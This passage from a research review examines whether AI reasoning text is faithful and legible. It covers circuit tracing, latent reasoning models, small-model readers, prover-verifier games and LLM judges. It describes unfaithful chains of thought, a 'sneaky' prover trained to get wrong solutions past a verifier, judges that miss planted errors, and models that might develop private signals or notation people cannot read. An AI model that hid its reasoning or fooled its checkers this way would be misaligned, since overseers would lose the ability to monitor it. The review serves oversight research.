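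The graphs leave out a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The substitute network only approximates the original. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, so it can't explain why the model used the suggested answer at all. When a graph shows no calculation, the model may still have done one that the method missed.

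A written step can also match only one of several computations. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led to Austin, but there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The step "Dallas is in Texas" would describe only part of the computation, and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the step was real would not show this.

### Longer reasoning texts

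Each graph explains a single token, while a reasoning text can have thousands. Levy and colleagues argue that researchers need methods that follow a computation across many passes through the model.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, make tracing cheaper by choosing a few tokens in each sentence. They look for places where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what came next. Each link between features has a weight:

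A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active feature s is, and w(s→t) is the strength of its effect on t. A trained network condenses each sentence's graph into a list of numbers. The system then measures how much the sequence of graphs differs from a second sequence representing the written sentences. It treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness.

On four sets of questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the system classified 69% to 78% of texts correctly, compared with 53% to 74% for an LLM judge that read only the text. An earlier tracing method ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

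But "correctly" here means in agreement with human annotators, who labelled the texts by visible signs, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. Shen and colleagues trained and tested their system on such labels. If people can't judge faithfulness by reading, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, these scores don't measure how well the system detects it. The sequence that represents the written sentences also comes from the model's activations, so the system never compares the computation with what the sentences mean to a reader.

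### Where human judgement comes back in

People choose what a probe should detect, name the features and decide which ones to group. They also decide how closely a computation has to resemble a written step to count as a match. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to describe the features, but the descriptions are still meant to make sense to people.

These choices can affect what researchers find. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models. They report that the models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them using a method the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. This looks nothing like a rough estimate combined with a table of last digits. The models the two teams studied may work differently, or the teams may have described similar computations in different terms.

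A natural-sounding description of a feature can still fail a test. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as their description implied. People chose the description, but the result didn't depend on whether anyone found it convincing.

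So this method is partly independent of human standards. Interventions can show that a description is wrong, but they can't find a computation that nobody thought to look for or knew how to describe. If the model uses an unfamiliar method, researchers are therefore more likely to leave it in the unexplained part of the graph than to mislabel it.

### Reasoning without text

Some experimental models reason without writing anything, so readers have no steps to judge. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a latent reasoning model called Coconut, which takes the list of numbers its last layer produces and feeds it back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. That list could in principle represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a token commits the model to one word.

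Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI, in two small language models. They converted each hidden step into the ten words it most resembled. In one problem, Carmen does three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model must find the total time. The words for successive steps included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the results a person would write down. They could find a complete known solution in the hidden steps for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems the models answered correctly.

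Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, show why such matches need a control. They trained a comparison model with fixed "pause" tokens in place of the outputs that CODI feeds back into itself. Intermediate results appeared even more often in this model than in CODI, so finding them doesn't show that feeding outputs back produced them. The researchers also removed CODI's hidden steps and the comparison model's pause tokens, then measured accuracy again.

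| Model | Graph puzzles | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut and CODI evidently didn't need their hidden steps to solve the graph puzzles, although earlier researchers had seen signs that Coconut searched several paths at once. On arithmetic, both did much worse without the hidden steps.

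A model may also use steps that it could do without. To test whether hidden steps influence answers, Aswal and colleagues copied each model's steps from one problem into its work on another. On arithmetic, the answers of the three models that feed outputs back shifted strongly towards those they had given to the first problem. One of these models, the altered version of Coconut, was more accurate with no hidden steps, so a step can influence an answer without improving it. On the graph puzzles, copying the steps had no effect.

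*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) is more optimistic and calls hidden steps "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". Its evidence is that the hidden steps resemble written ones and that a simple calculation can recover one from the other. As with probes, this doesn't show that the model uses the information the hidden steps encode.

When there is no text to compare, researchers have to describe the model's computation themselves. Searching for known solutions reintroduces a human standard, because a model that used a valid but unfamiliar method would fail the search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also tried a test that needs no known solution, in which they proposed a step, changed the problem, and checked whether the hidden step changed as predicted. They could confirm a full sequence of steps for most correct answers, but only for a minority of wrong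 ones.

These results may not carry over to other latent reasoning models. Coconut's training replaces written steps with hidden ones, and CODI learns to imitate a model that writes its steps out, so it isn't surprising that their hidden steps resemble human solutions. A model trained only to reach correct answers may be less likely to reason in steps that people could recognise.

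## Using other models as readers and checkers

Researchers can also judge reasoning text by giving it to a second model. If a small model can finish a problem after reading part of a larger model's working, or can tell sound solutions from flawed ones, the text is clear enough for at least that model. Researchers can score both tests against known answers, so no person has to judge whether the text makes sense. Asking a model to rate the text takes less work, but it relies much more on human standards.

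### Finishing another model's work

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the first three sentences of a larger model's reasoning and had them finish the problem. They repeated this with the first six sentences, then nine, and so on to the end. A text's "transfer utility" is the small model's average accuracy over all these points:

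transfer utility = average over x of P(correct answer | question + first x% of the text)

The text for the triangle problem has five steps. Suppose a small model is tested after each one. It answers wrongly after the first two steps, but correctly after the third, "25 + 144 = 169", and after the last two. It is right at three of five points, which gives a score of 60%. The method resembles rollouts, except that a weaker model continues from each step.

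The study compared 12 openly available reasoning models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and law-school logic (LSAT). The readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. The scores counted only problems that all 12 models had solved. The table shows the MATH results for six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Transfer utility |
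|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 54.9% |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 34.2% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 57.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 52.8% |

Roytburg and colleagues' data don't clearly support their conclusion that the most accurate models write some of the least usable text. Of the four most accurate models, two from OpenAI ranked 8th and 10th for transfer utility, but Kimi-K2 ranked first and DeepSeek-R1 third. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.35, and with only 12 models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in four. *CoT-X* (2025), which passed reasoning between eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, found that text from larger models was more useful to many readers.

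Length was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.68. Half of a long text usually contains more working than half of a short one. But length doesn't explain everything, since QwQ-32B and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output both averaged about 1,300 tokens on MATH yet scored 52.8% and 40.6%. Terse models such as GPT-OSS-120B may also leave out steps that a weak reader needs, as specialists do in proofs.

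### Following a text and checking it

A small model can answer correctly without following the reasoning. If a text gave the answer in its first sentence, the reader could copy it, and the text would score close to 100%. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the readers' first correct answers were spread through the texts. They found that a text's score was only weakly related to how early the answer appeared. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) distinguishes copying from building on partial reasoning and from solving a problem the reader could have solved anyway.

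A reader reaching the correct answer also doesn't show that the steps were valid. A reader given the invalid step "Cancel the 6s to get 1/4" for the fraction 16/64 would still answer correctly.

Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to check complete texts for mistakes. On MATH problems that most of the larger models had failed, Phi-3-Mini flagged 73% of Kimi-K2's wrong solutions but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Texts that were easier to continue were generally easier to check as well, except on the science questions. There, Kimi-K2 had almost the highest transfer utility, but Phi-3-Mini flagged none of its wrong solutions. The researchers think that small models lack the scientific knowledge to check such texts. A reader without that knowledge can follow a wrong argument to its conclusion as readily as a correct one.

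### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can reward a model for writing solutions that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover's.

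Each round of the game had two phases:

1. The verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions, using the known answers.
2. The prover trained to play two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

In the next round, the verifier's training data included the solutions it had wrongly accepted, so the sneaky prover needed new kinds of errors to get past it. In one late example, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet of rooms, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to 4 gallons, so each person pays $100. The correct result is 2.875, so 3 gallons are enough and each person pays $75.

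The game is meant to have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has both, but in practice they could test the verifier against only a few kinds of attack. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, but a person may get even a prescribed check wrong.

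Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the solutions were also clearer to people. They collected almost 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging such solutions.

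Over successive rounds of the game, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as solutions written before any of this training. The game therefore prevented a loss of clarity, but it did not make the solutions clearer than they were at the start. The prover's own accuracy also improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone.

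The paper also reports that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. That result is much weaker, because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable if one model solves the problem and another explains the solution. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a "translator" to rewrite a solver's solution in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. A "sneaky" translator tried to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

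The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A model trained with a version of the original game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that the model in the original game had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They did no tests with people, so it is unknown whether the translations were clearer to human readers.

The translation is a separate document, so it can help someone check an answer without showing how the solver reached it. The translator could replace the solver's method with a different one. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" when its answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker condition than requiring it to reflect the computation behind the answer.

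Two models can also question each other without any special training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. The procedure placed about half of the answers in a high-confidence group. These were correct more often than the rest (59.0% compared with 31.0%), but about four in ten were still wrong.

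### Asking a model to rate the text

LLM judges usually give an opinion on the text instead of using it for a task. Emmons and colleagues ask an LLM judge to score both legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer.

The instructions to the judge use the example of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 2 for coverage because it skips the steps that lead to 25. The full calculation gets 3 if it doesn't mention Pythagoras's theorem. A small model might find the hypotenuse equally well from either text, so the scores reflect what a person would want explained.

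To test the judge, Emmons and colleagues damaged good texts by encoding them, inserting nonsense or deleting paragraphs, and the scores fell as expected. Undamaged texts from five models averaged between 95% and 99% for coverage. GPT-OSS-120B scored 96.7%, although small models got relatively little from reading its reasoning in the transfer study. This difference may arise partly because the two studies used different problems and the small models saw mostly incomplete texts, but a strong judge can also fill gaps that would stop a weak reader. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability affects which omissions it accepts.

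In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested model judges on errors planted at known steps. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had approved every step, and had a model rewrite one middle step in each so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed. Three models from 2025 then judged either the rewritten step, given the steps before it, or the whole solution. The researchers repeated both tests with the original steps to measure false alarms.

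| Judge | Altered step flagged | Original step flagged | Altered solution flagged | Original solution flagged | Altered step located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged more of the altered single steps than any other judge, but mainly because it flagged steps more readily. Its ability to tell altered steps from originals (d′) was about 2.15, the same as GPT-4.1's, while o4-mini's was about 2.7. With whole solutions, d′ fell to between 1.1 and 1.8 because the judges flagged about half of the originals. PRM800K's labels contain mistakes, so some of those flags may have been right, but probably not most of them.

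The judges were more likely to miss errors expressed in words. When o4-mini judged single steps, it caught 93% of the alterations that changed only a number, but 81% of those that reworded the step more substantially. The steps it wrongly accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols, and it tended to justify accepting them with phrases such as "a valid next step". This resembles the human habit of approving a step because it sounds right.

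All three judges also gave scores that were too high when steps were missing. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, average coverage scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3 out of 4. The reference score was 2.2, but that was also a model's judgement, made by GPT-4.1 with access to the deleted steps. The judges' scores did fall as Mittal and Arike deleted more steps, as in Emmons and colleagues' tests, but not by enough.

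### When models miss the same errors

A second judge helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. If the three judges' misses had been independent, all three would have caught about 72% of the altered single steps (0.827 × 0.947 × 0.920). All three caught 79.8%, so their misses overlapped more than chance would predict. This may be because the judges had similar training, but some alterations may also be hard for any reader, and a few may not be errors at all, since a model wrote them.

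Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. That would require flagging a step whenever any one judge objects. The combined judges would then flag at least 29.6% of sound steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 flags that many on its own.

Similarity may also have caused problems in the prover-verifier game. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they may also have chosen poor training settings. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power failed too, probably because it was too weak to check anything.

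A model may also be able to use a similar model's text more easily for reasons unrelated to the text's quality. *CoT-X* found that reasoning transferred best within a model family, and suggests that related models write and read in more compatible formats. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, changing the reader made little difference to the rankings, even with a third reader from another developer. But all the readers were trained on large amounts of human text, so they could still share a bias toward familiar wording.

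Agreement between models that have read the same text is also weak evidence because they may all have adopted the same faulty argument from it. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) gives one model's reasoning to other models and counts how often this changes a correct answer to a wrong one, as well as how often it corrects a mistake.

### Text that works for models but not for people

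These methods depend on human judgement to different degrees. In the transfer test, the small model's answer is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of the text. The prover-verifier game also uses known answers and needs no human ratings, unlike training on human approval. An LLM judge still relies on human criteria, through its rubric and the text it was trained on. That suits Emmons and colleagues, who want to know whether a user could spot bad reasoning. They advise against training models on the scores, because a model could learn to raise its score without becoming easier to monitor.

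Because the other methods do not depend on human judgement, a text can pass them without making sense to people. In an early round of the game, the verifier gave a high score to a wrong solution that few people would have accepted. The solution discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the relatives of women who sell it.

A prover and verifier that train together could also develop a private signal, such as a particular phrase in every correct solution. The sneaky prover makes this harder because it can copy the phrase into wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence of this. In the first round, a very small model could learn to tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly, so the verifier could have relied on style instead of correctness. By the last round, the small model did no better than chance.

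But the sneaky prover would not stop the pair from developing a compact notation that really helped the verifier check solutions, even if people might be unable to read it. In this experiment the text stayed readable, perhaps because both models had first trained on human-written mathematics. That can't be the whole reason, because the prover trained only for correct answers started from the same point and its text still became unintelligible. The small verifier evidently helped keep the text readable, but a verifier that had learned from other material might have accepted text that people couldn't follow.

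Neither Roytburg and colleagues nor Kim and Lee tested human readers. The evidence that text suited to a small model also suits people therefore comes mainly from Kirchner and colleagues, whose contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school problem.
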